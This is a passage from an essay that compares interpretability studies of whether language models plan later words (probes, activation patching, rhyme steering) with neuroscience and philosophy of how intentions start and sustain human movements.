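A language model is much easier to record than a brain. Researchers can copy its activations at every layer and run it again on the same text as often as they like. They don't need to average over many trials to see a signal, but they still have to work out what the activations represent. The usual method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and learns to predict something about the model's later output.

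Earlier studies had looked for signs of the next few tokens. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked whether the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model has written anything, predict features of the whole response. They set six tasks:

| What the probe predicts | What the model has to do | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | Answer a general question | – |
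| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem | – |
| Which of four animals appears | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | 25% |
| Which of five answers it picks | Explain briefly, then choose | 20% |
| Whether its answer is right | Analyse a difficult question, then choose | 50% |
| Whether its verdict on a claim fits the facts | Discuss the claim, then support it or express doubt | 50% |

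Dong and colleagues used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and their versions without chat training. For each task, they trained the probes on 60 per cent of the examples, chose the best settings on 20 per cent, and tested on the rest. The probes beat chance at all four classification tasks. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and more weakly in the versions without chat training. The probes also worked, less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset, so they had not just learned patterns specific to one dataset. Within each family, the probes predicted better on larger models.

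A probe could sometimes succeed for trivial reasons. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes-or-no questions in the language of the prompt, English or French. A probe could distinguish "yes or no" from "oui or non" just by detecting the language. To prevent such shortcuts, they chose features that the first word of the response would not reveal. In the multiple-choice task, for example, the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer.

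This precaution doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on the prompt. A request for a detailed explanation usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date. The network has to represent the request to respond to it, so a probe could learn to predict length from the request even if nothing in the network represented length. A useful comparison would be the accuracy of a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

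Counting every predictable feature as part of a plan is also odd. A probe can predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right, but a model that gets a medical question wrong presumably did not plan to. The activations may contain signs that the question is difficult, just as someone might predict a poor result from a student's nervous face.

Dong and colleagues also applied probes at several points during the response. The probes predicted the animal well at the start, less well in the middle and better again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model begins with an overview, then focuses on the next few words, and then returns to the planned content. If a single state sustained the choice of a fox throughout the sentence, we might expect accuracy to stay steady. But the probe uses only the current token's activations, so it may miss a choice that is still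 available in the key-value cache.

### How far ahead the prompt's activations reach

A powerful probe might also work out an answer that the model has not worked out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided training a probe to predict the output. They compressed the activations into a small set of codes, and measured how much the code for the prompt reveals about the code for the model's state at each later token. Their measure, mutual information, is defined for two codes *A* and *B* as:

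I(*A*; *B*) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If the codes are independent, every fraction equals 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0. If *A* has two equally likely values and each always occurs with its own value of *B*, the mutual information is one bit. Because compression discards detail, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare mutual information only within the same experiment and don't treat it as an amount of planning.

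Researchers trained models the size of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued strings according to the rules of a made-up grammar. The prompt's activations carried quickly decreasing information about later states, down to about a fifth of the initial value after ten tokens. In the second, the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points, and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2, such as 1, 11, 8, 2. In this task, the information did not fall steadily. On short routes, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first.

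One explanation is that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person solving a maze might. Another, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also mention, is that the point next to the goal is less uncertain. Either way, we should not expect a model to have a single planning horizon, or assume that training on next-token prediction limits it to planning one token ahead.

The puzzles had two correct routes and a decoy. When the model solved a puzzle with short routes, its activations on the prompt carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it did not write as about the decoy. For puzzles with long routes, the ratio was 1.45. The model solved 92 per cent of the short puzzles and 60 per cent of the long ones. The unused route may have mattered if the model compared it with the one it chose. But an observer who found only the unused route in the activations might mistake it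 for the route the model planned to write.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two states affects the other. It cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs either. Wu and colleagues could tell those two apart only by changing how they trained their models.

### An agent before and after its reasoning

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model had to reach a goal by moving up, down, left or right around walls. It received the whole grid as text and wrote out its reasoning before choosing a move, so the researchers could compare its activations before and after the reasoning.

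They first tried to recover the grid from the network's activations. A probe with a hidden layer could identify what was in a square about 75 per cent of the time using activations from before the reasoning, but only 60 per cent using those from afterwards. It located the agent and the goal approximately, often marking several neighbouring squares too. A linear probe was far less accurate, so the network doesn't seem to store this map in a simple form.

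A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It had to output all ten at once, because a probe that produced them one by one could use its early guesses to fill in a plausible route. The probe got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time using activations from after the reasoning, compared with 41.5 per cent using activations from before it. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations gave better predictions. With them, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases.

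The 7.3 per cent figure is less remarkable than it looks beside random guessing, which would get one move right 25 per cent of the time and five in a row about 0.1 per cent of the time. Routes across a grid are not random. An agent often goes several squares in the same direction, so a probe could beat random guessing by learning only what typical routes look like. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the probe was not itself solving the grid.

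The change during reasoning resembles the shift from a distal intention about the whole route to a proximal intention about the next step, but the reasoning the model writes in between may already name the move. According to Arghal and colleagues, the probability that the model gives to its chosen move approaches 1 after the reasoning. The move is nearly certain by then, yet the probe still misses it a third of the time. A probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that information is missing, and even an accurate probe is not good evidence that the model uses the information it detects.

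The agent's mistakes provide better evidence that it relies on something like the recovered map. On average, 58 per cent of its poor moves would have been good if the map had been accurate. But a preliminary test of causation gave mixed results. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer at the formatting tokens, the kind of place where their probes had read the map, had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move.

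### Prediction without use

One can predict a model's later output without finding a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) shows this with a model that always outputs the same token and another that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. If a model always writes "the", a probe could predict its hundredth word perfectly from any of its activations, or without using them at all, even though the model does no planning.

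Real models vary their output, so the probe has to find something in the activations that varies with it. Even then, the model may not use what the probe finds, or may use it only later, when it chooses its output. Suppose a story begins on a farm. The activations represent the farm, and a probe trained on many stories learns that stories set on farms tend to mention hens. The model may choose a hen only several words later, when it attends to the earlier text through its cache. The probe would predict the hen correctly, and the farm would help explain why the hen appeared, but the model would not yet have chosen a hen when the activations were recorded.

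Libet makes a similar inference, from a signal that comes before a movement to a process that aims at it. In the accumulator model, however, the early fluctuation is a cause of the movement, whereas the information that a probe reads may have no effect at all. Both cases show that reliable prediction doesn't establish a signal's causal role, which Searle's and Mele's accounts depend on.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the animal task from Dong and colleagues. They first repeated the probing with Llama 3 8B and several Qwen3 models. On Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with how often its predictions are right, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. Probes on two of the Qwen3 models came close, and probes on the others scored below 0.5.

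They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. At the last token of the first prompt, they replaced the activations in every layer with those from the second. If that token held the choice of animal, the model should then write the second prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, and the models usually still wrote the original animal. The replacement worked more often in Llama 3 8B than in the others, so the information at that token may have had some influence.

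Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the task requires planning. In one continuation, a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage. "Small" and "curious" would suit many other animals equally well, so the model did not need to select "fox" before writing them.

The test changed only one token, so it doesn't rule out a plan somewhere else in the prompt. The rest of the first story stayed in the cache, and the network could have used it to arrive at the original animal again. The network could also have spread a choice over several tokens, so replacing one might not be enough. But the probe had read the animal from the last token, and if the choice had been there and controlled what the model wrote, replacing that token should have changed the animal far more often.

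## Correcting and stopping human movements

Experimenters have to interfere with a movement while it is happening to find out what keeps it on course, because recordings from before it began cannot settle this. They can shift the target while someone is reaching for it and see whether the hand follows, which tests whether anything guides the movement. They can also signal the person to stop and find out how late the signal can come and still work. This seems to test whether anything sustains the movement, though the test is less direct than it looks.

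### Targets that move during a reach

Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc (1986) had people point, without seeing their hand, at a light that appeared off to one side. The eyes jump to a new light at about the time the hand starts moving, and people see very little during the jump. On some trials, the experimenters moved the light during the jump. Participants did not notice, yet their hands went to the new position.

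Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, timed the correction when people did notice the change. Participants reached out to grasp an object, which sometimes moved just as the hand set off. They had to grasp it in its new place and say "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the move. The hand's acceleration peaked 120 milliseconds into an ordinary reach, but at 107 milliseconds when the object moved, so the hand was already responding by then. Participants said "Tah!" 420 milliseconds after the object moved, more than 300 milliseconds after the correction had begun.

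Part of this gap is probably the time it takes to produce a syllable. Castiello and colleagues checked that the two tasks did not slow each other down, but that doesn't show how long after becoming aware people spoke. The speed of the correction is better evidence. In Haggard and Magno's experiment, people waiting for a tone took 231 milliseconds to begin a muscle response to it. The reaching hand responded in 107 milliseconds, less than half that time. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but 107 milliseconds seems too short for someone to notice that the object has moved, form a new proximal intention and act on it.

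Starting a movement and correcting it also seem to depend on partly different processes. *Automatic Online Motor Control Is Intact in Parkinson's Disease* (2017) describes an experiment in which people reached for a target that made either large jumps, which they noticed, or small ones, which they didn't. Patients with Parkinson's disease took longer than healthy people to begin reaching, but they corrected their reaches normally whether or not they had noticed the jump.

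People can also be wrong about what their own hand is doing. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) asked participants to draw a straight line to a target while watching only a line on a screen, with their hand out of sight. The computer rotated the displayed line by up to 10 degrees, and participants kept it straight by moving their hand off to the other side. When asked which way their hand had gone, they tended to indicate a direction close to straight ahead.

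Corrections can even go against an instruction. Pisella and colleagues (2000) told participants to point at a target and to stop if it jumped, but some of their faster movements turned towards the new position anyway. The intention to point apparently kept guiding the hand because the intention to stop had not yet taken effect.

When Robyn waved at her cat properly, her hand would have followed the cat along the windowsill. These experiments suggest that much of this could happen before she noticed that the cat had moved. Her intention still matters because it makes the cat, rather than a passing fly, the target. But a faster process keeps her hand on that target.

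### A race between going and stopping

The stop-signal task, which Gordon Logan and William Cowan developed in 1984, measures how quickly people can cancel a movement. As *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) describes it, participants respond to a "go" signal, typically by pressing a button. A "stop" signal occasionally and unpredictably follows, and they have to withhold the press. The later the stop signal comes, the more often they fail to stop.

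When a person successfully stops, there is no response to time, so researchers use a model to infer how fast the stopping process was. In the race model, the go signal starts one process and the stop signal starts another, and whichever finishes first determines whether the person responds. The usual calculation assumes that the stop signal does not change the speed of the go process.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant's reaction times on ten trials without a stop signal are 340, 370, 390, 410, 420, 440, 460, 490, 530 and 600 milliseconds. On ten other trials, the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the go signal, and she fails to stop on four of them. If the go process runs as usual, it should beat the stop process only when it is fast, which here means on the fastest four trials in ten. These have reaction times of 410 milliseconds or less, so the stop process must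 finish about 410 milliseconds after the go signal. It began at 200 milliseconds, which gives:

stopping time = 410 − 200 = 210 ms

The model also predicts that if the stop signal came at 250 milliseconds, the stop process would finish at about 460 milliseconds and she would fail to stop on about seven trials in ten.

The assumption that the two processes don't affect each other may not always hold. *Stopping eyes and hands* (2014) found evidence against it in more than 6,000 measurements from each of six highly trained participants. *Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process* (2023) reports that it fails when people start moving a wrist and a foot together and then have to stop only one of them. A calculated stopping time is therefore an estimate, probably most reliable for a single, simple movement.

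Muscle recordings also show that people who successfully stop themselves from pressing a key have sometimes already begun the movement. In one experiment in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* (2020), ten people had an average stopping time of 216 milliseconds and avoided pressing the key on 51 per cent of stop trials. But on 53 per cent of these successful trials, their finger muscles still produced a burst of activity about half the size of the burst in a full key press. So people began the movement and stopped it partway on roughly a quarter of all stop trials, and their muscles showed no detectable response on only about another quarter.

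### The latest moment to cancel a movement

In the stop-signal task, the experimenter decides when people should start moving. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) describes a game against a computer in which people chose when to start. Schultze-Kraft (2016) gives a fuller account in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*. Ten participants each sat with one foot near a pedal. After a light turned green, they waited two seconds and could then press the pedal at any time. They won points if they pressed it before the light turned red.

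At first, the light turned red at random times. The experimenters used recordings from this stage to train the computer to recognize each participant's readiness potential. In the next two stages, the computer turned the light red whenever it detected one. Before the last stage, the experimenters told participants that the computer was trying to predict their movements and asked them to be unpredictable.

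| How the trial ended | Random red light | Computer predicts | Computer predicts, participants know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed with no red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Showed no movement after the red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Knowing about the computer did not help participants win, and their readiness potentials kept the same shape. How far they got with a movement depended on when the light turned red. When they pressed despite the red light, it had usually changed after their calf muscles became active. When they began to move but did not finish, it had changed at various times, starting about 200 milliseconds before muscle activity. When it changed earlier than that, they hardly ever moved.

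The early red lights might have been false alarms, shown to people who were not about to move. As a check, the computer kept the light green on 40 per cent of the trials in the last two stages and only recorded when it would have turned the light red. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a real movement. So on other trials, some people who saw an early red light were probably about to move and cancelled in time.

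Another brain signal, a drop in certain rhythms that accompanies preparation for movement, provides weaker support. A classifier for this signal scored 58.9 per cent on recordings made just before red lights that no movement followed, and 50.5 per cent on recordings made before random red lights. Guessing would score 50 per cent. This suggests that people were preparing to move on some of the trials in the first group, but many of the others could have been false alarms.

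Schultze-Kraft and colleagues call the time around 200 milliseconds before muscle activity the point of no return. Signals take only 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the calf, which is too short to explain it. Schultze-Kraft attributes it mainly to the time a stop signal needs to take effect, which is also around 200 milliseconds. If so, the 200 milliseconds reflect how late a stop signal can come and still prevent the movement, and don't show that the movement itself becomes unstoppable at that moment.

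The figure should therefore vary with the signal and the person. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* notes that it probably also varies from trial to trial, and *Probing for intentions* cites Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate of 130 milliseconds. A second limit falls later, between the first muscle activity and the press. That interval averaged 316 milliseconds, and early in it participants could still avoid completing the press.

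If Mele is right that a proximal intention takes less than 231 milliseconds to produce muscle activity, then in many of the early cancellations the participant had not yet formed one when the light turned red. These participants may have cancelled only an urge or some preparation, rather than a proximal intention, while keeping their general intention to press at some point.

The presses that people began and then abandoned are more relevant to what sustains an action, because they show that a movement can start without finishing. They don't show that an intention was keeping the movement going. A car stops if the driver takes her foot off the accelerator or if she brakes, but only in the first case does it stop because it lost what was sustaining its motion. Stopping in the race model is like braking, since a separate process overtakes one that would otherwise have continued. The experiments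 therefore fit Mele's view that a persisting intention sustains the movement, but they fit equally well with the view that the movement runs by itself until something interrupts it.

### Feeling an intention and making a movement

Desmurget and colleagues (2009) electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel an intention to move a limb or their lips. With stronger stimulation, they believed they had actually moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made their mouths and limbs move, but the patients denied having moved.

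The patients who wrongly believed they had moved resemble William James's patient, who thought he had raised his arm. The patients who moved without knowing it were less aware than Penfield's, who had no experience of acting but did feel their hands move.

The findings are awkward for Searle. According to Proust, he holds that activity in the premotor cortex realizes the experience of trying, but stimulating that area produced movement without the experience, and stimulating another area produced the experience. Searle could fairly reply that an electrode does not reproduce what the premotor cortex does when someone tries to move. He would still have no direct evidence that the experience and the cause of the movement are the same thing.

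The parietal stimulation results are less of a problem for Mele's account because he does not define proximal intentions by how they feel. The patients may have felt something closer to a strong urge to move than to being settled on moving. If so, the fact that mild stimulation produced no movement doesn't count against his account, since people often have urges they don't act on.

### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

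Pacherie had used motor representations to fill in the content of Searle's intention-in-action. Between 2006 and 2008, she developed a different model, in which they form a separate level of intention. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, update this model. It has three levels:

| Intention | What it represents | What it controls during the action |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | A goal and a plan, often in general terms | Whether the action still fits the agent's reasons and other plans |
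| Proximal | The planned action, fitted to the situation the agent perceives | Progress towards the immediate goal |
| Motor | The goal and the movements for reaching it, in a form suited to the motor system | The precision and smoothness of the movement |

Suppose someone intends to drink her coffee before a meeting. As she reaches for the cup, the tray tilts and the cup slides an inch. Her motor intention adjusts her hand before she notices. If a colleague moves the cup to the far end of the table, she sees this and walks round to get it, guided by her proximal intention. If she then learns that the coffee belongs to the colleague, she has reason to reconsider her distal intention, because drinking the coffee would conflict with her other aims.

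All three levels are active at once. Mylopoulos and Pacherie contrast this with Bratman's view that an intention about the future is replaced by one about the present when the time comes. Their model fits the Channel swimmer better, since his plan to reach France still affects what he does halfway across.

Intentions above the motor level are useful when habit would produce the wrong movements. Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, imagines an opera star who knows *Don Giovanni* well and joins an unfamiliar production for one night. Some of his practised movements would be wrong on the new stage. By studying the set and rehearsing a few scenes, he forms intentions that hold these habits back, which his motor intentions alone could not do.

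Pacherie's model suggests that different states sustain different parts of an action. A motor intention keeps the hand moving along a suitable path, while a proximal intention keeps the person engaged in reaching for the cup. The model also suggests that many cases of basic deviance lack the relevant motor intention. When the climber's fingers open out of fright, for example, his intention has caused the movement without a motor intention for letting go. But Chen's examples show that the presence of a motor representation isn't enough, so Pacherie has to require that the motor intention produce the movement.

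Brozzo objects that motor intentions are not really intentions, because people have limited conscious access to them and they don't combine freely with beliefs and other attitudes. Brozzo concludes that they can't meet the demand for consistency that applies to ordinary intentions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that they are stretching the word "intention", but reply that proximal intentions constrain motor intentions from the start and that monitoring at the three levels normally removes any conflicts that develop. This, they argue, makes motor intentions indirectly consistent with the agent's other aims. The reply seems to defend the model well, but not to justify calling these states intentions. For Mele, intending to do something involves being settled on doing it, and nobody is settled on a particular angle of the elbow, so a motor intention is closer to part of the mechanism that carries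 out an intention.

### Connecting an intention to a motor representation

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* that some motor representations are about outcomes such as grasping, and that these help to direct an action at its goal. Their argument draws on a comparison of two kinds of pliers. Ordinary pliers grasp an object when the hand closes, and reverse pliers grasp it when the hand opens. Some activity in the motor system accompanies the grasping whichever way the hand moves.

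Butterfill and Sinigaglia deny that motor representations are intentions, because the two have different formats. A line on a map and a list of directions can describe the same route, but the map makes the route easier to reverse, while the list makes landmarks easier to pick out. Intentions are like the list because people can reason with them. Motor representations seem to have a format tied to the body. For example, imagining moving an object takes about as long as moving it, and imagining grasping a cup takes more effort when its handle points the wrong way.

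The interface problem arises from this difference in format. An intention and a motor representation have to agree on the goal of a movement, and their agreement can't be just luck, as it was when the two errors in the philosopher's motor system cancelled out.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that an intention points to a motor representation. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that this solution assumes what it was meant to explain. An intention must select the right motor representation before it can use that representation to refer to anything, just as someone pointing out a route on a map must already know which line to point to.

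Mylopoulos and Pacherie's own solution relies on learning. A figure skating fan may know what a triple salchow is without being able to do one. A skater who has learned the jump has what they call an executable action concept. When she uses this concept in a proximal intention, it activates a motor schema, a stored outline of the movement. The schema for a reach, for instance, leaves open the distance to the target, the speed of approach and the angle of the elbow. Perception then fills in these values to produce a full motor intention.

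This account does not settle how the learning works in detail, but it explains why intention and movement agree without the agent having to translate one format into another. Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out that Shepherd, who holds that some intentions have both formats, also allows that a learned link can connect an abstract intention with the right schema. If such a link is enough, the evidence he cites does not seem to require a second format.

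Daniel Burnston adds that an intention cannot fix everything about a movement. Someone who intends to pick up a cup could use many grips, and the right one depends on the cup's size, shape and position. He holds that the intention only biases the motor system towards a suitable range of movements. Wayne Wu suggests that it does so by making the agent attend to the cup, so that what she sees of it sets the details of her reach.

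Some evidence suggests that what people know about an object affects these details. McIntosh and Lashley (2008) used matchboxes from two familiar brands, one of which normally came in boxes 25 per cent larger. They made a replica of the larger box at the size of the smaller one. People opened their hands wider for the replica than for a real box of the same size. The result shows that the motor system does not rely only on an object's visible size, although knowledge of a brand is not an intention.

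### Dividing the work between levels

Mele's claim about initiation fits this picture better than his other claims do. He needed to allow ordinary steps between a proximal intention and the motor commands while excluding nervousness. A learned schema for the intended movement is a good candidate for an ordinary step, and nervousness is not such a schema. His claim about guidance has to be split in two, because the plan determines which object the agent reaches for while the motor level makes the fastest corrections.

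The claim that an intention sustains an action is most plausible for longer actions. Someone crossing a street would stop if she gave up her intention to cross. But if giving up an intention takes as long to affect the muscles as seeing a red light does, giving it up in the last fifth of a second of a movement would come too late to change the movement. Mele therefore needs to make the same allowance for the end of a longer movement as for the flick of a finger.

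Searle's account has more trouble because it gives one state several features. An intention-in-action is supposed to specify the movement in detail, last until the movement is over, and be what the agent experiences in acting. The motor intention specifies the movement in detail, but Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants were largely unaware of what their hands were doing. If Searle identifies the intention-in-action with the motor intention, he can no longer support it by appealing to the experience of acting, and if he identifies it with the proximal intention, he has to give up much of the detail.

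Over a few seconds, people plainly adjust what they are doing to what they intend. It is less clear whether an intention keeps influencing a single reach once the reach has started. A sceptic could hold that the intention merely triggers the motor system, which then does everything else. In Pisella's experiment, the hand followed the target even when the person intended to stop, but this shows only that a new intention can arrive too late to prevent a correction. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to replace one proximal intention with another halfway through the reach and leave everything else the same. So far, experimenters can change people's intentions only by giving them something new to see, hear or feel, which can itself affect the movement.

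## Altering a model's planned words

Researchers can come closer to replacing an intention mid-action in a language model than in a person. They can change one pattern in the model's activations, leave the text as it is, and see which later words change. The timing of the change determines whether they learn what starts an output or what sustains it, and they have usually made the change before the output begins.

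### A rabbit at the line break

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the couplet about the carrot. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete it, always taking the most probable token, and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then looked for features, patterns in a model's activations that researchers interpret as each representing one concept or output. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

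When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model became much more likely to end the next line with a different rhyming word. One such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", differs from the original well before the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped cause the model to write "like", which begins the original line's comparison with an animal.

Suppression shows only that the line depended on these features. It would give the same result if the "rabbit" pattern had disrupted the later passes and "rabbit" had come out by luck. Replacing the content is more informative. The researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended in the added word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and adding "rabbit"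 produced a line about a path lit for a lone white rabbit. The output varied with the content of the added state, as the sensitivity condition requires. In a poem about rain, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model does not always plan. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

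All these changes took effect at the line break, so they show that a state present there can start the line towards a particular word. They do not show whether that state continues to affect the output as the model writes the line. Later passes can read the altered state from the cache, but the line might change even if they did not.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen base a definition on this experiment. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept that meets two conditions:

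- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that token or concept, somewhere beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce a context that suits it.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If a representation of "Austin" is already active at "Texas", and removing it stops the model from writing "Austin", that would be forward planning. It would probably not be backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. Neither kind of planning requires the representation to keep having an effect, so a state could meet both conditions by having an effect once.

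Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun before writing it. When "a" was correct, all five models chose it more than 80 per cent of the time. Only the largest model exceeded 80 per cent when "an" was correct, and the two smallest never chose "an".

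The researchers found the relevant features using transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate the feed-forward part of each layer and break its computation into features. Then, at the word "is", they changed the features for the planned noun. Setting these features to zero when the model had chosen correctly made "an" less likely. When it had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where the right word was "a", and multiplying random features did not help.

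A feature for "accountant" might make "an" more likely through a simple association between the two words. To check, Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features, so that the planned noun's feature could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, so the noun's feature seems to act largely through other features that promote the right article. This is good evidence of backward planning, but the change takes effect only one token before the article and two before the noun, so the model barely has to sustain the plan.

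Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a different test. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it directly promotes that token and if subtracting it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token. If a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only immediately before it, they classify the model as improvising. They compare early changes with late ones, which most of the other experiments do not.

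They applied the test to the small model Gemma-2-2B. It completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" began to affect its output only at the last step. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. One task was to sort pairs of items by the second item in each pair, which requires the number 1 in the code because Python counts from 0. Subtracting a feature for "1" while the model was choosing a comma made it close the bracket instead, and it never wrote "1".

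It is doubtful whether this feature was a plan. The earliest one that Nainani and colleagues identify was in the network's first layer, at the word "sorted", where the network has had little chance to combine information from different words, so the feature may reflect what usually follows "sorted" in code. Their test also seems too strict in one respect, because a state that left the next token unchanged would fail it however much that state shaped later words. Someone who means to end a line with "rabbit" may begin it with "His", the same word she would have used without that ending in mind.

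### Words that lead up to a rhyme

A couplet leaves more room for planning than an article such as "an" does. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3-32B write first lines on 43 topics, kept 985 of the lines and had the other models supply the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then multiplied the features for the first line's rhyme sound by −3 at the end of that line and added features for another sound at seven times their usual strength. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the words before the rhyme also changed more than they would have through random sampling.

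Backward planning requires these words not only to change but also to suit the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each line and had the model supply it again, while still steering it towards the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the words written under steering, so the changes had not helped it reach the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models seldom plan far ahead.

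They also traced how the larger models usually find a rhyme. The model starts the second line with little preparation. Towards the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In a few couplets, the model seemed to prepare a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before "in the night". Adding such features to ordinary stories sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "a recurring dream".

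Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found more evidence of planning. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. To get the pattern, they averaged activations at the end of first lines that share a rhyme and compared two such averages:

steering pattern = 1.5 × (average for new rhyme − average for old rhyme)

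Maar and colleagues added the pattern at a single token at the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new rhyme appeared about as often as the normal rhyme did without steering, except in the models that rhymed worst to begin with.

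To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what was left without steering. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When they repeated this with lines written under steering, the models supplied the new rhyme about as often.

Maar and colleagues found that steering a model to alter the rhyme also shifted the probabilities of words before the end of the line. A model that improvised, writing until a rhyming word happened to fit, would not change its early words in this way. It might still do well on the previous test, because its lines would lead naturally to their last words. Together, the two results make a fair case for backward planning.

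The two tests also measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model still had access to the new rhyme and could produce it with little help from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so their test can better detect slight preparation in the words themselves.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

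Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This fits Ma and Rui's results. They found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break in this way, but they did not test Gemma 2.

Ma and Rui replaced all the activations at one token and one layer with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, rather than adding a pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the last word worked well in the lower layers but mostly stopped working around layer 30. Replacing them at the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time. Ma and Rui call this change a handoff.

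The handoff from the last word to the line break happens from lower to higher layers as the network processes the first line, not over time as the model writes the second. By about layer 30, attention at the line break has copied the rhyme from the last word, so a change to the last word in higher layers comes too late. Replacing the outputs of five attention heads at the line break produced the other rhyme 46 per cent of the time. A stricter version, in which the heads received altered information only from the last word, raised this to 57 per cent. The main results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs.

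The location of the change matters because altering activations at the last word of the first line gives ambiguous evidence of planning. In the lower layers, activations at that position mostly represent the word itself, so altering them may amount to replacing "wing" with "light". A model that stored the word and computed a rhyme only later would respond in the same way. A line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme represented there is a better candidate for something prepared in advance, though it may be only a copy of the sound to be matched. Anthropic's features for "rabbit" and "habit" are stronger evidence of planning because they represent particular words that had not yet appeared.

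Maar and colleagues also prevented later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to parts of the first line. When they blocked both the last word and the line break, the model could no longer complete the couplets well. When they blocked only one, it still did well, though the words leading up to the rhyme fit the rhyme best when neither was blocked. The model therefore seems to have more than one source for the rhyme and may rely on one when the other is blocked.

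### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Where the change was made | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
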